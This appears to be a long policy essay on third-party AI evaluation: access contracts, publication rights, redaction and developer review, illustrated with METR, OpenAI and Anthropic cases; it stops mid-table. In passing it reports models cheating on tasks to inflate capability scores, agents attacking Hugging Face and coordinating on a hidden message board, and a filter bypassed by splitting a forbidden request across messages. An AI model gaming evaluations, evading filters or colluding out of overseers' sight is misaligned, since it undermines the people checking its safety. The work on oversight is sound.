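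These results are only suggestive, because the classifiers were tiny, the language models were much smaller than frontier systems, and a better method might get more out of the same access than these auditors did. Still, they suggest that an evaluator measuring ordinary performance could ask for a bigger usage allowance instead of internal access. Charnock and colleagues were more doubtful about such exchanges, because a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour) may be very hard to find from outside, however much else the evaluator knows. Both views can be right, since they concern different faults. Access mattered most for catching a dishonest developer, which is awkward because that developer has the most reason to refuse it.

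Evaluators largely avoid the dilemma when a model's weights are downloadable, because anyone with enough computing power can inspect its activations without the developer's permission and publish the results. With closed models, keeping a distance from the developer has a serious drawback, because the public is already using the model when testing begins.

### A break-even example

Deeper access can leave the public less informed if it makes evaluators publish less of what they find. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model has a serious problem. An evaluator with shallow access finds it 45% of the time and always reports it. One with deep access finds it 90% of the time but publishes only a share p of its findings. The public then hears about the problem from the second evaluator with probability 0.9p, which is greater than 0.45 only if p is above one half.

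To break even, an evaluator with deep access must publish a share of its findings equal to the shallow detection rate divided by the deep one. If deep access raised detection only from 45% to 60%, the evaluator would have to publish more than 75% of its findings to do better than one with shallow access. An evaluator should therefore be more willing to accept secrecy when looking for deception than when measuring something outsiders can measure nearly as well.

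So far an unpublished finding has counted for nothing, but a developer that hears about a problem privately may fix it. Let a published finding be worth 1 and a finding that only the developer hears about be worth v. If the deep evaluator tells the developer everything it finds, depth is better when

0.9 × [p + (1 − p)v] > 0.45

which, as long as v is below one half, means

p > (0.5 − v) / (1 − v)

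| Value of a private warning, v | Share of findings the deep evaluator must publish |
|---|---|
| 0 | More than 50% |
| 0.2 | More than 37.5% |
| 0.4 | More than 16.7% |
| Above 0.5 | None |

If a private warning does more than half as much good as publication, deep access is worth having even if the evaluator never publishes anything. A warning may do that much good when it reports a hole in a monitoring system, which the developer wants to close anyway. But it may do almost no good when it reports that managers ignored a known danger, because the managers already know and only outsiders could make them change course.

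Softening a finding falls between publishing it in full and withholding it. If the deep evaluator publishes 70% of its findings but softens half of those enough to halve their value, it does as much good as publishing 52.5% in full. With v at zero, that is barely more good than the shallow evaluator does.

Readers also draw conclusions from an evaluator's silence. Suppose one model in five has a serious problem. When the shallow evaluator reports nothing, the chance of a problem falls from 20% to about 12%. When the deep evaluator reports nothing, readers who believe it publishes everything it finds will put the chance at about 2%. But if it publishes only half of its findings, the true chance is about 12%, unless the developer has quietly fixed the problem. The public then learns no more from the deep evaluator's silence than from the shallow one's, but believes the model is five times safer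 than it is. Stock analysts in Lim's model could likewise be better informed and still give false reassurance.

Nobody has measured p for any AI evaluator. An evaluator could estimate its own p by privately listing its serious findings before it drafts a report, then counting how many appear in the published version without being softened.

### Whether depth has to cost independence

In the example, an evaluator accepts a lower publication rate in exchange for deeper access. But METR had both deeper access and more freedom to publish in its 2026 pilot with four companies than in its 2023 tests of GPT-4.

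Working inside a company does not guarantee evaluators full access or the freedom to publish everything they learn. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in, three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. According to Goyal and colleagues, they were limited to seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact any non-public information.

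Bargaining power explains some of this variation. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, observe that evaluators have very little while testing is voluntary, because a developer that dislikes the terms can refuse testing without consequences. METR's reputation probably helped it in the pilot, since a report from an unknown evaluator would have done less for the companies' credibility. METR also made concessions, including the silent exit, in exchange for its stronger publishing rights.

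METR has published an unwelcome verdict despite having deep access. After using access to non-public information to review the section on the dangers of automating AI research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." It objected to the small sample, coarse questions and framing of a survey Anthropic had relied on, and said the argument left out ways research could speed up substantially. Anthropic did not drop METR afterwards. In November, METR published a review of the same section in Anthropic's August report, according to METR's list of updates.

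METR rejected the reasoning behind a safety claim, which is better evidence than its complaints about short testing windows. But a less prominent evaluator that accepted the same depth of access might get much worse terms.

Evaluators could strengthen their position by asking developers for the same conditions. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which calls for full editorial control and a ban on rewards that depend on the findings. If every credible evaluator held to those conditions, a developer could not get looser ones by inviting a different evaluator. A legal requirement for developers to arrange outside testing would strengthen evaluators' position further, though Bucknall and colleagues warn that a badly drafted requirement could leave developers unable to protect their models.

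### Dividing the work

The public can have both kinds of testing if different organisations do them. Suppose the deep evaluator in the invented example finds everything the shallow one finds, and more. The public then hears about the problem with probability 0.45 + 0.45p when both evaluators test. If the deep evaluator publishes only 30% of its findings (p = 0.3), that probability is 58.5%, compared with 45% for the shallow evaluator alone and 27% for the deep one alone. The deep evaluator might also publish more, because it would be embarrassing to omit a problem that the other evaluator then found.

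This works only if the outside group does not rely on the same developer for favours. OpenAI's November agreements were with four assessors (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce), who may well disagree with each other, but all four depend on OpenAI for access. The AI Evaluator Forum wants companies to let embedded evaluators publish such disagreements. That would be useful, but it would not replace an outside group that has no access to lose.

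Government institutes may struggle to do the deep work because they can face both a developer's refusal to submit a model and their own government's limits on what they publish. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British institute in September 2026. US officials had reportedly told CAISI to pause its public reports, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

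### Protecting both sides' secrets

Technical tools may let evaluators go deeper without learning so much that they cannot publish. Bucknall and colleagues point out that evaluators have secrets as well. If a developer sees the test questions, it can train the next model on them, and the test becomes worthless. Let P<sub>M</sub> be what the developer wants to keep private and R<sub>E</sub> what the evaluator needs from it, while P<sub>E</sub> is what the evaluator wants to keep private and R<sub>M</sub> what the developer needs in return. There is a mutual privacy problem when

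P<sub>M</sub> ∩ R<sub>E</sub> ≠ ∅ and P<sub>E</sub> ∩ R<sub>M</sub> ≠ ∅

Each side needs something the other wants to hide. An evaluator looking for deception may need activations that could help a thief reconstruct the model. The developer needs to know that the evaluator is staying within the agreed limits, and the easiest way to check is to read the evaluator's queries, which reveals the test.

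A company that knows a test too well can game it. Volkswagen programmed its cars to recognise the official emissions test from cues such as the position of the steering wheel, and to reduce their emission controls at other times. An AI developer would not need such software, because it usually knows when an evaluator is testing and runs the model itself. If it can read the evaluator's queries, it can also anticipate an embarrassing result and prepare its objections before the evaluator has written anything.

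Bucknall and colleagues consider three remedies. A neutral intermediary could watch the whole process and tell each side only what it needs to know, but developers would have to give it some control. Cryptographic proofs can verify facts about a model without revealing the model, though researchers have so far used them to protect developers, not evaluators. The most promising option is a secure enclave, a sealed part of a chip where the test can run without either side reading the other's data. One proof of concept could run only benchmarks and revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried enclaves with software from OpenMined, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

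Evaluators who hide a test from the developer lose the developer's help with it. After seeing the 2023 audit by METR's predecessor, Anthropic staff said they could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if they had known more about the methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that a developer could instead give evaluators more information and access, even if the evaluators then waste some time rediscovering what the developer already knows.

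Enclaves would weaken a developer's best argument for controlling what an evaluator publishes, since an evaluator who never saw the trade secrets could not leak them. But the developer could still withhold access to its next model, so an evaluator could be afraid to publish what it found using the enclave.

### Testing again after release

An evaluator can recover some independence by repeating its tests on the public product. If a model helped with cyberattacks before release and still does, the evaluator can publish the later result and let others confirm it. If the two results differ, the developer may have fixed the problem or released a different version. Auditors at AAL-2 would check for a different version by comparing statistical signatures of the tested and released models.

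The developer might object that the evaluator knew where to look only because of confidential information. Companies planning a merger handle a similar problem with "clean teams", which see the secret material but stay out of decisions where it could create a conflict of interest. An evaluator could similarly give the later test to staff who took no part in the early one, or have another organisation design and run its own. The new testers would then miss some problems that the first group could have pointed out.

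Retesting works best for abilities that show up in a model's answers. It cannot reveal whether the developer's internal monitoring has gaps or whether staff overrode a warning before the launch. To answer those questions, the evaluator needs access inside the company, and the public depends on what the access agreement allows the evaluator to say.

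## Writing the access agreement

An access agreement is the contract under which a developer lets an evaluator test a model or read internal documents. Most of these contracts are private, and outsiders know them mainly from what evaluators disclose in their reports. But evaluators have published standards for the terms they want, and developers have published guidance on outside testing. Both groups discuss in detail how to test a model. Evaluators also address who controls the public report, which the two main industry documents do not cover.

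### What evaluators and developers have published

The evaluators' main standard is AEF-1, which comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent testing organisations. METR staff contributed to it, and METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) describes it as a standard on the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations. *AI Evaluator Forum*, the invitation to the network's San Diego launch from the nonprofit research lab Transluce, lists speakers from Transluce, METR, SecureBio and RAND, as well as a former acting director of CAISI.

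SecureBio helped develop the standard and explains how it applies each part in its *Principles and Practices for Model Assessment*.

| Part of AEF-1 | What SecureBio does |
|---|---|
| Sufficient access and resources | Tests a version as close as possible to the final product, and asks for another without safety filters or safety training |
| Conflicts of interest | Asks some companies to cover its costs, never accepts funding that depends on results, and discloses the funding or lack of it |
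| Analytic autonomy | Chooses its own methods and controls the analysis, interpretation and write-up |
| Transparent methods and results | Publishes which tests it ran, the settings, the results and the access it had |
| Sensitive information | Withholds hazardous details and protected intellectual property, and indicates whether this materially affects its conclusions |

METR's *Our approach to working with AI companies* sets out its principles for projects "that the public might rely on to understand risks". According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its approach to transparency gave it the right, in its latest work with Anthropic, to tell readers that Anthropic had redacted something and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material.

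In its May 2026 playbook, OpenAI gives detailed advice on how to test models and what a report should contain, but doesn't cover who may publish the report, whether the developer reviews it first, or what the developer may remove. It makes the recommended details "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns" without specifying who judges those concerns. In practice OpenAI does hold review rights, since its staff had to approve METR's text on GPT-5.6 Sol.

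The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading developers, published a report on third-party assessments in 2025. The report recommends that assessors have independent judgement and report their results comprehensively. It also recommends that developers provide "only the minimum information necessary" and that assessors follow confidentiality agreements. It does not include a right for assessors to publish, and it lists protocols for sharing findings as future work.

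These omissions don't prove that developers oppose publication. OpenAI was mainly writing about testing technique, and the Frontier Model Forum was describing practices that differ between its members. But if a developer wants control of the text, the evaluator can't cite either document to argue against it.

### The terms a negotiator will meet

| Clause | Version that protects candour | Version that endangers it | Developer's legitimate interest |
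|---|---|---|---|
| Scope and method | The evaluator chooses its tests and will publish a report | The developer approves each test, or the results are for internal use | Valid tests, run safely |
| Access window | A minimum number of working days, counted from delivery of a working model | Access "until launch" | Launch dates move and computing power is scarce |
| Confidentiality | A closed list of secrets that excludes the evaluator's findings | Everything the evaluator learns, even the fact that it tested | Keeping know-how from rivals and attackers |
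| Authorship | The evaluator writes and publishes its own report | The developer approves the text or publishes its own summary | Correcting factual errors |
| Removal | Only listed kinds of information, with a notice to readers | Any non-public information, with no notice | Protecting customers, legal advice and model designs |
| Comments | A fixed period, after which the evaluator may publish | "Reasonable time", or a clock that restarts with each draft | Time to check facts and repair a dangerous fault |
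| Leaving | The right to publish survives, and either side may announce the end | The evaluator hands everything back and stays silent | Cutting off access quickly after a security breach |
| Renewal | A term of several releases, with written reasons for any refusal to renew | A new invitation for each model | Replacing a poor or careless evaluator |

Small evaluators can rarely afford to sue a large company, so they should prefer terms they can use without going to court. If a developer promises ten days of testing and delivers four, the evaluator will probably never get the other six. But if the agreement gives it the right to tell readers about the shortfall, it can easily do so.

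### Scope, method and time

The scope clause can determine whether there will be a public report at all. The Frontier Model Forum counts the work of outside experts who design tests for a developer's internal use as third-party assessment. An evaluator hired on those terms may not be allowed to publish anything, so the contract should list a public report as one of the deliverables.

Defining the scope as a question also helps. METR, for example, proposes to analyse whether a developer's internal agents could cause serious harm without being caught. An evaluator with that question can pursue any relevant evidence, but if the agreement sets a fixed list of tests, the developer may object that an awkward discovery is out of scope.

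Developers have good reasons to care about method. OpenAI distinguishes between testing the most a model can do, testing how well its safeguards hold, and comparing it with other models. Running every model with the same software makes a comparison fair, but it can understate what a model could do with better tools. Cheating can inflate results. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks about 13 hours long, but the estimate fell to about six hours once human reviewers discounted the successes the model obtained by cheating. OpenAI could fairly have complained if METR had published only the higher figure.

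OpenAI asks evaluators who measure its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline test with Codex, its coding tool. This is harmless as a minimum, but if a contract made the company's preferred setup the only valid one, OpenAI could dismiss a worse result from any other setup. The evaluator should agree to run the baseline and keep the right to add its own tests.

The playbook also helps an evaluator who gets too little time. OpenAI recommends that reports state the test's budget and call the result a lower bound if performance was still improving when the budget ran out. An evaluator could cite this advice when a developer objects to a sentence about a rushed test. SecureBio goes further in its principles, committing to say publicly when its access was insufficient and to explain how the shortfall probably affected its judgement of the risk.

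### Secrets on both sides

Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can address much of this concern with their own security measures. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to information that only a few staff may see. An evaluator with a system like this can argue for a narrower secrecy clause, because it guards against leaks without restricting what the evaluator may conclude.

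The contract should protect the evaluator's secrets too. SecureBio keeps some test tasks entirely to itself and compares models' scores on them with their scores on other tasks. A model that does much better on the tasks outsiders have seen may have trained on them. SecureBio bans companies from training on its tests, withholds the solutions to its private tests, and reports only summary statistics.

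A developer that can't see the questions or the scoring has some reason to doubt a bad result, so the contract could let a neutral expert check a sample of the tasks.

### Control of the public report

These terms can vary a lot even between the same two organisations, as Anthropic's agreements with METR show. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that let Anthropic veto publication and redact any part of the text. They report that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed no conclusions while Anthropic reviewed the text. They expected different terms in future.

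By the time their review appeared on October 20, Anthropic had announced better access terms for the METR team working inside the company. According to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), Anthropic gave up its veto and may require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged communications, and information about model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

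In its two reports of November 5, METR describes a broader right, under which Anthropic could redact *any* non-public information. METR may have agreed to this before the October announcement. The difference matters because nearly everything about an unreleased model is non-public, including the evaluator's own new findings. This right gives a developer something close to a veto over the evidence, even if it has formally given up its veto over publication.

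METR could still disagree with Anthropic in public under these terms. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In the accompanying assessment, METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

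A right to publish conclusions is not enough. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that readers should be able to form their own view from the evidence without trusting the evaluator's judgement. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. The essay also argues that companies will find it harder to get away with hiring "overly-friendly evaluators" if every evaluator has to explain its evidence and methods. Cotra accepts some limits on disclosure, and notes that even METR's detailed report on the Hugging Face break-in omitted its prompts and code.

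SecureBio's rule on what developers can remove from reports is stricter than METR's November terms. Developers see SecureBio's reports early and may point out confidential business information, but they have "no authority to redact our results to conceal performance or unfavorable findings".

This rule depends on the developer's motive, which is hard to prove. A company that wanted to remove an embarrassing failure rate could call it commercially sensitive, and might sincerely believe that. SecureBio does not say who would settle such a dispute. A contract could avoid the question of motive by stating that success rates, failure counts and the evaluator's conclusions never qualify as confidential business information.

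An evaluator's published principle also binds only the evaluator. OpenAI says it reviews and approves what its outside assessors publish, and SecureBio has tested several OpenAI models before release. Readers would have to see the contract to know whether the evaluator's principle or OpenAI's approval rule prevails when they conflict.

SecureBio publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's where disclosure is appropriate, so that nobody takes its findings out of context. This right is valuable even when the developer is honest, because a company that writes the only public account can accurately quote an evaluator's most favourable sentence and leave out the one that qualifies it.

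### Deadlines, leaving and renewal

A developer that dislikes a report may find it easier to prolong its review than to refuse permission to publish. A fixed comment period, like the week's notice in METR's pilot with four companies, prevents this delay. If the report reveals a fault that attackers could exploit, the contract can allow more time for the technical details while letting the evaluator publish the finding on time.

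Evaluators also need to be able to leave. SecureBio reserves the right to change or decline an evaluation if protections against harmful use of its testing are inadequate. A clause that lets either side end the work at once, and lets both announce that it has ended, would be safer than the silent exit in METR's pilot.

The evaluator should also keep enough of its own material to run the tests again. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said that repeatable tests and the evaluator's expertise matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Requiring the evaluator to delete everything on leaving would make the tests much harder to repeat.

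The Frontier Model Forum describes developers as engaging assessors at the times and depths they consider most useful, so the developer decides whether to renew access. Under SecureBio's rule on funding, payment may not depend on the findings, and an evaluator could ask to extend that rule to future access. The developer's motive for refusing access would be hard to prove, so the contract should at least require written reasons for a refusal.

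### A serious finding two days before launch

A hypothetical agreement gives an evaluator ten working days with a new model before launch. The evaluator writes its own report. The developer has five working days to comment and may remove only customer data, model designs and instructions that would help an attacker. Either side may end the agreement at any time, which ends the right to publish but not the duty of secrecy.

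On the Tuesday before launch, the evaluator finds that the model's biology filter fails when a user splits a forbidden request across several messages. The model gives dangerous help in 22 of 40 attempts. That afternoon the evaluator sends the developer a short draft report, which gives the count but not the wording of the requests.

An exit clause that ends the evaluator's right to publish lets a developer block a draft that it can't veto and that contains nothing it may remove. The developer can end the agreement the day before it launches the model, and the public then hears nothing from the evaluator, even if the two sides spent weeks negotiating over redactions.

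Changing a few words would have produced a different result:

| Change to the agreement | What the public learns | When |
|---|---|---|
| The right to publish survives the end of the agreement | The fault and the count | Six days after launch |
| The right survives, and urgent findings get a 24-hour review | The fault and the count | The day before launch |
| The right survives, but the developer may remove any non-public information and the evaluator may say so | Perhaps only that redactions affected the conclusions | Six days after launch |
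| The right survives, but the developer must approve the text, with no deadline | Whatever the developer approves | Whenever it approves it |

If the agreement protects the evaluator's right to publish, the length of the developer's comment period determines whether customers learn about a fault before they can use the model. A 24-hour review would give the developer little time to show that the evaluator had made a mistake, and a false alarm just before a launch could be expensive. The agreement could therefore reserve the 24-hour review for results above a threshold set in advance, such as the model giving dangerous help in more than a tenth of attempts. If the developer repaired a faulty filter and the evaluator confirmed that the repair worked, a fair report would include both the fault and the repair.

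### The next invitation

A good contract can protect the report an evaluator is writing now, but the developer can still decline to sign another contract. Gyges objects that METR "has no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion". According to Сизов, Anthropic has compared METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks. But a bank can't remove its examiners because it disliked their last report.

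A contract covering several releases can postpone the penalty for criticism. Suppose an evaluator expects to lose all access when its contract ends if it writes a critical report, and also sees a 30% chance at each release of losing access for unrelated reasons. If it criticises the first model under a one-release contract, it loses access from the second model onward. Under a three-release contract, it loses access only from the fourth. The chance that its access would have survived those two extra releases is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, so the longer contract cuts the expected loss of access from criticising the first model by about half.

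By the third release this protection is gone, and the evaluator is as exposed as it would be under a one-release contract. The parties could avoid this by agreeing on each renewal before the evaluator starts its last report under the current term.

Even while the contract is in force, a developer's staff can become less helpful without breaking it. Anthropic encourages employees to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, but a contract can't enforce that openness.

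Anthropic is also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early talks with several more organisations, including Hugging Face. More testers benefit the public, but they also mean that Anthropic could let its agreement with METR lapse and still say that outsiders test its models. If the agreement required both sides to announce a lapse and the reason for it, journalists would at least know to ask about it.

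## Handling the developer's review before publication

An access agreement can give a developer four rights over an evaluator's draft. A right of notice lets the developer read the draft and prepare a reply. A right of factual correction lets it point out mistakes, though the evaluator decides whether to accept the corrections. A right of removal lets it take out confidential material, and a right of approval lets it block publication of the whole report.

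In practice these reviews overlap, because the same few people at the developer read the draft and send back one set of comments. A lawyer checking for trade secrets may add that a paragraph seems unfair, and an evaluator who hopes to test the next model has a reason to accept that comment. METR's reports on OpenAI and Anthropic, published between August 2025 and November 2026, show what each kind of review has changed.

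### When OpenAI had to approve the text

METR published its evaluation of GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. A "Note on independence" at the top told readers that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required review and approval of the text. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, later listed the redactions in a comment on the forum LessWrong:

- details and specific language from an "assurance checklist"
- some longer extracts from the model's reasoning
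- some context about an interim report that METR had sent OpenAI on August 1

Sato wrote that none of this affected METR's conclusions or tone, and that such a review was reasonable for a public document not meant as formal oversight.

The checklist is a set of assumptions that METR asks the developer to confirm, such as that nobody trained the model to hide its reasoning. METR can't verify most of the answers. In its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR published only its own summary of OpenAI's answers. According to the summary, there was no "direct" training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. A reader would want to know whether OpenAI chose the word "direct" and what indirect pressure there might have been.

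A developer's answers to an evaluator's questions can be wrong even when nobody means to mislead. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) reports that Anthropic first indicated on its checklist that it had put a negligible amount of training pressure on its models' written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its own report. METR was allowed to describe this exchange but not to publish the checklist answers.

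The missing context about the interim report could have helped outsiders judge what OpenAI knew before the launch. METR sent that report six days before it published, so the full account might have shown which concerns OpenAI had already heard and what it did about them. There is no sign that OpenAI had anything to hide, but readers would most want to check the launch decision.

OpenAI kept the same right over METR's next two evaluations of its models. During the evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI warned METR on November 12 that a bug might have affected the version it was testing and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later and published on November 19. The warning was a useful factual correction, since METR might otherwise have published results for a faulty model, but METR had to collect its main results and write them up in about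 two days.

METR put an almost identical note on its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation in June 2026. Both notes record that METR may freely publish anything that depends only on public access or information, which is a useful limit on OpenAI's power. METR could therefore repeat an ordinary capability test after release and publish the result without asking OpenAI, but it could not do this with raw reasoning or OpenAI's answers about training.

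### The comparison OpenAI removed

The clearest example of a single requested cut comes from METR's October 2025 review of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. Before releasing the model, OpenAI had fine-tuned it to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. METR reviewed the method for these experiments and made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI said it had adopted nine of the 17.

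METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the six urgent recommendations and only partly addressed the other, which asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as having "High" capability. "High" is the level at which OpenAI considers a model's abilities dangerous.

METR's draft discussion of OpenAI's response to the sixth recommendation compared OpenAI's published paper with an earlier version that METR had seen in confidence. OpenAI asked METR to remove the comparison because OpenAI treats the content of pre-release drafts as confidential. METR agreed and disclosed the change in a footnote, where it described the removal as the only material edit and said its conclusions and takeaways had not changed.

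The remaining text was still critical. METR wrote that OpenAI had not published clear criteria. It also wrote that when it raised the matter again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" but did not share them, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them. But readers can't tell how the two versions of the paper differed. OpenAI might have deleted a criterion it had once been ready to publish, or just reworded a vague sentence. A deleted criterion would justify a much more serious criticism, and only OpenAI and the people who saw the draft know whether METR could have made it.

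### Letting the evaluator judge the redactions

In the 2025 sabotage review, METR assessed a report that Anthropic had written about its own models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic gave METR the original and redacted versions and asked it to comment publicly on the redactions. METR considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were good, whether it had balanced its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether the missing material affected any of METR's disagreements.

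METR found the redactions small and justified. They covered details such as how Anthropic filters training data and how its models differ across generations, and the public version marked each one. At METR's suggestion, the final report also disclosed that Anthropic had shared an estimate of the increase in effective computing power used to train Opus 4. METR considered the estimate itself and some details about Opus 4.1 to be the only redactions that mattered to its assessment.

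Under a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic had the right to review METR's text before publication. Anthropic made no changes and agreed to link to the text.

An evaluator that can see the redacted text can assess the redactions for readers, who can't do so themselves. But if a developer leaves evidence out of its report altogether, there is no redaction to assess. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on Anthropic's February 2026 report, notes that Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any specific redactions. Anthropic's report still relied heavily on non-public evidence, including internal test suites and a staff survey that Anthropic only summarised. METR did not review whether it was appropriate to keep that evidence private.

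A long review can also change the document under review. METR reviewed the sabotage report from August to late October 2025, and both METR and Anthropic revised their texts during that time. An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version lists three significant and nine minor, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the problems. The fixes are good for safety, but someone who read only the final texts would think Anthropic's original argument was stronger than it was. METR gave both sets of numbers in a footnote.

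METR found a better way to show this in March 2026, when it published separate reviews of two versions of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, with an appendix explaining how the reviews differed. In May, it again published an original and an updated review, this time of the section on automated research, and recommended that readers use the original, which covered the report as METR had first received it. Anthropic could still respond to the criticism and improve its report, but METR's first review remained public.

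### The Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI had more influence on the wording of the report about its models' attack on Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) write in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI agreed from the start to let them give a general description of the scope and terms of their work. Where OpenAI used its right to redact other non-public information, the two sides tried to agree on words to describe the gap. A statement on the first page says that no other redaction was important to the conclusions.

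The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from the models' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. The brackets were important because a paraphrase is partly the investigators' interpretation of the evidence. In one extract that remained verbatim, an agent exclaims "OH MY GOD!" when it finds other agents on a hidden message board. A paraphrase saying that the agent was pleased would be accurate, but readers could not judge its reaction for themselves.

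The report also improved because OpenAI read the drafts. OpenAI first invited the investigators for two days. After they raised questions in their first draft about how OpenAI had chosen the data, it invited them back for further experiments. After they warned in their second draft that the data were incomplete, it invited them again and supplied more transcripts. They started with about 285 transcripts and ended with about 1,300. If they had published the first draft without showing it to OpenAI, they would have had more control over the text but much less evidence.

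OpenAI's comments went beyond errors and secrets, however. Wijk and colleagues write that they edited "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" in response to its feedback. METR had said of both GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's review led to no changes in tone. The edits may have been harmless, since a developer can fairly object to a loaded word or a confusing paragraph. But Wijk and colleagues don't list them, so readers can't tell whether the edits generally made OpenAI look better.

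The investigators say in a footnote that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to examine the next serious incident, and that this "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive claims. They were concerned about future investigations by anyone, as well as METR's relationships with companies, so their motive was partly public-spirited, but it could still have made the report gentler.

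OpenAI also published its own report on the incident, which drew on theirs. They did not see it beforehand.

### Whether the terms have improved

| Published | METR's subject | Developer's right over METR's text | Disclosed effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Approval | Checklist wording, reasoning extracts and context on an interim report removed |
| October 2025 | gpt-oss methods | Approval | One material edit |
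| October 2025 | Anthropic's sabotage report | Publication review | None |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Approval | No change that METR considered problematic |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Approval | No change that METR considered problematic |
| August 2026 | Hugging Face attack | Redaction of any non-public information | Reasoning extracts cut to 30; emphasis and tone edited |
| October 2026 | Anthropic's section on misalignment | Veto and redaction | None |
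| November 2026 | AI research at Anthropic | Redaction of any non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative removed |

The developers' formal rights have weakened somewhat, but unevenly. The Frontier Risk Report needed no company's approval in May 2026, but OpenAI kept its right of approval over the GPT-5.6 Sol text in June. Anthropic gave up its veto that October.

The largest disclosed removal came under a right of redaction, but Anthropic twice had a stronger right and removed nothing. This difference probably has more to do with the subject of the assessments than with the contracts. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks on the November assessment, interviewed about 15 employees and saw internal performance data on unreleased models. Much of that would interest a competitor, and Anthropic told METR that it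 was removing information that could speed up other developers. The recent removals may also look larger by comparison because they were disclosed more fully. METR did not say how many small changes OpenAI had requested in the earlier reports.

The clearest improvement is that METR can now tell readers more about redactions. In 2025, readers learned about the GPT-5 redactions from a forum comment. By November 2026, METR had an agreed right to say whether its findings depended on missing material, much as the evaluators' standard AEF-1 calls for, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

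That table is valuable, but it doesn't replace the evidence. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. Lorica notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outside experts might well have interpreted it differently, but they can't examine it.

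METR's access let it expose a difference between Anthropic's private and public accounts. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's public report in August described the speed-up from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it called a speed-up above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. OpenAI had removed a similar kind of comparison from the gpt-oss review a year earlier.

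METR labels its September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 a "Partnership", but it uses the same label for GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, where OpenAI had to approve the text. Readers can tell from the label that the developer was involved, but they need to check each report's terms to find out what the developer could remove.

### Keeping a review log

An evaluator can make its dealings with the developer much easier to check by keeping a log, whatever rights the contract gives the developer:

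1. Before sending the draft, save a dated copy and write down each main conclusion with the evaluator's confidence in it. The evaluator can also publish a hash of the file, a short code computed from its contents that reveals nothing about them. If a court or regulator later sees the draft, it can confirm that the evaluator did not alter it afterwards.
2. Record every change the developer requests, including those it makes by phone, with the reason it gives.
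3. Sort each request as an error, a secret, a hazard or an embarrassment. Someone who does not deal with the developer day to day should check the sorting.
4. Publish the number of requests of each kind, how many the evaluator accepted, and whether any of them affected a conclusion or the evidence for it.

The evaluator should still correct a frozen conclusion if the developer proves that the result behind it came from a faulty test, and should record the reason for the change.

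| Kind of request | How to recognise it | What to do |
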